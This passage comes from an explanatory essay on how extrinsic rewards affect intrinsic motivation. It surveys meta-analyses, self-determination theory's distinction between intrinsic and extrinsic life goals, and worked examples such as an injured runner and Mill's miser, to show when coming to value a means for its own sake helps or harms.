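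Researchers then spent decades arguing about how general the effect was. After combining about 100 studies, Cameron and Pierce (1996), in *The Debate About Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation*, argued that rewards did harm only under narrow conditions that teachers and employers could easily avoid. By contrast, Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999), in *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards*, reviewed 128 studies and found that praise increased people's interest but tangible rewards tended to reduce it, especially in children. When Cameron replied, Deci, Ryan and Koestner (2001), in *The pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation*, accused her group of repeating the errors of its earlier analyses.

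*When do extrinsic rewards undermine intrinsic motivation?* (Lehtivuori, 2023) re-examined the evidence using 142 randomised laboratory experiments. The table gives the average difference between rewarded and unrewarded people in standard deviations, which measure how much people in a group typically vary. A figure of −0.42 means that about two-thirds of unrewarded people chose the activity more than the average rewarded person did.

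| What the reward was for | Free choice after the rewards stopped | Interest people reported |
|---|---|---|
| **Taking part** | −0.42 | −0.16 |
| **Finishing the task** | −0.48 | No significant effect |
| **Doing the task well** | −0.24 | +0.11 |
| **Positive feedback** | +0.33 | +0.26 |

Unexpected rewards had almost no effect on free choice (−0.04), as in the experiment with the pens. The table also suggests one reason why the researchers disagreed. Averaging the results for praise and prizes partly hides the effects of both, and researchers will find less harm if they ask people about their interest than if they watch what people do.

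The row for doing a task well is puzzling, because people reported more interest in the activity but chose it less. Perhaps a prize for good work encourages people by showing them that they are good at the activity, but also leads them to expect a prize for doing it. If so, neither measure alone shows whether they still want to do the activity for its own sake.

The effect is harder to find outside the laboratory. Lehtivuori also combined 42 samples of workers and found no overall link between rewards and employees' interest in their work. People with higher base salaries were slightly more interested (a correlation of 0.19, where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one). For performance pay, the correlation was only 0.05, but it varied greatly between studies and was −0.10 where employees felt the pay was meant to control them. These correlations don't show what caused what, since interesting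 jobs may pay better. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* mentions another exception, a review of 65 data sets from people with intellectual and developmental disabilities, in which rewards did no harm on average.

### Can rewards create an interest?

Lepper and his colleagues chose children who already liked drawing, so their experiment doesn't tell us how a reward would have affected children who didn't. Bardach and Murayama, in *The role of rewards in motivation*, argue that rewards can help people who aren't yet interested. A pupil might start reading about the Romans to earn stickers, then become curious about Rome's relations with the tribes at its borders. What she learns can raise new questions, help her see why the subject matters and make the next book easier to understand. Eventually she may no longer need the stickers. If her teacher then emphasizes them heavily, she may start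 to wonder whether they are the reason she reads, and enjoy reading less.

This would explain how rewards can both create and weaken an interest, depending on when people receive them. It also fits Allport's view that unfinished activities are the ones that keep people motivated. Bardach and Murayama admit there is little direct evidence for it so far. They cite a study in which people who had been paid to exercise kept exercising more after the payments stopped, though that could be habit. In another study, people expected a task to be less pleasant if it came with a bonus, but those who were offered the bonus enjoyed the task more.

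Bardach and Murayama's view conflicts with self-determination theory, which Deci and Ryan developed to explain how people's need for autonomy and competence affects their motivation. According to that theory, a person can come to identify fully with an activity she does for its results, but this kind of motivation never turns into enjoyment of the activity itself. Bardach and Murayama think it can, because people learn from both kinds of reward in much the same way. The disagreement is partly about words. Even if the pupil's wish for stickers never literally turns into curiosity, she started out wanting stickers and ended up curious, which is the change that interested Mill.

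### A different meaning of "extrinsic goal"

Self-determination theorists also divide life goals into intrinsic and extrinsic ones, but by what the goals are about. *Goals Values and Aspirations*, a guide to this research, counts personal growth, close relationships and improving the world as intrinsic goals, and being rich, beautiful or famous as extrinsic ones. This is different from asking whether someone wants a thing for itself, and from both distinctions that Korsgaard separated.

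| | Wants it for its own sake | Wants it only as a means |
|---|---|---|
| **"Intrinsic" to these psychologists** | A man who enjoys his friends' company | A salesman who makes friends to find customers |
| **"Extrinsic" to these psychologists** | Mill's miser | Kate, saving for whatever she will want |

The psychologists' findings are about the rows of this table, not the columns. In 2023, Emma Bradshaw and colleagues combined 105 studies with about 70,000 participants. People who cared more about goals such as growth and relationships tended to have higher well-being (a correlation of 0.24). Caring about wealth, fame and beauty had no clear link with well-being by itself, but people who put these goals ahead of the others tended to have lower well-being (−0.22). Studies that followed American college students over time found that those with extrinsic goals were no less likely to achieve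 them, but that achieving them didn't add to their well-being.

This evidence does not show that Kate should avoid goals she wants only as means. Her saving would count as an "extrinsic" goal only if she cared about being rich, and the evidence is most worrying for people who care more about being rich than about their friends. If anything, it is a reason for her to remember that she is saving for something else. The evidence is also mostly correlational, and unhappiness may lead people to pursue money.

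### When does the change help?

When a person comes to want a means for its own sake, they can pursue it more steadily. Suppose a run gives a woman 3 units of benefit to her later health and takes 2 units of effort. She should go, because she gains 1 overall. But on cold mornings she gives her later health only a third of the weight she should, so the run seems worth 1 − 2 = −1 and she stays in bed. If she comes to enjoy running, and the enjoyment is worth 2, the run seems worth 1 + 2 − 2 = 1 even on a cold morning, and she goes.

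It can also make her do the work better, particularly when other people can't easily check it. Allport's workman will sand the back of a drawer that no customer will see. Williams similarly argued that truthfulness serves a society best when people value it for more than its usefulness. *Intrinsic motivation and extrinsic incentives jointly predict performance* (2014), a meta-analysis by Christopher Cerasoli and colleagues, found that people's interest in a task better predicted the quality of their work, while incentives better predicted the quantity.

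The same change can do harm when circumstances alter. Suppose the runner injures her knee, and each run now does 6 units of harm to her later health. If she enjoys running only moderately, she will stop. But if she has come to love it enough that each run is worth 5 to her, then on a cold morning, when she again gives her health a third of its proper weight, the run seems worth 5 − 2 − 2 = 1. She goes, although the true total is 5 − 2 − 6 = −3. Her love of running used to make up for her short-sightedness, but it makes the results worse now that running harms her.

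Continuing with a means after its purpose has gone isn't always a mistake. A retired carpenter who still makes chairs, and gives them away, has gained something he enjoys. Allport's businessman, who made his fortune long ago, is worse off because he works himself into illness, and sometimes back into poverty, to carry on with his plans. If he still cares about his health and his family's comfort, he is giving up a great deal for work that was meant to provide them.

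The miser is harder to criticise in this way, because he may no longer care about anything his money could buy. By his present standards he is doing well, and only his younger self would call the change a loss. Mill judged acquired desires by their effect on everyone's happiness. He approved of the love of money up to the point where it did more harm than good, but thought people should cultivate the love of virtue as strongly as possible. Schmidtz's worry about the chess grandmaster also applies to the miser, who may be satisfied with his coins partly because he has lost the ability to care about anything else.

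Coming to love truth-seeking is probably safer than coming to love money. A miser can add to his fortune for years without asking what it is for, but someone who likes finding things out is more likely to ask what her own pursuits are for, and to notice when one of them has stopped being useful. She can still keep reading about a decision long after she should have made it.
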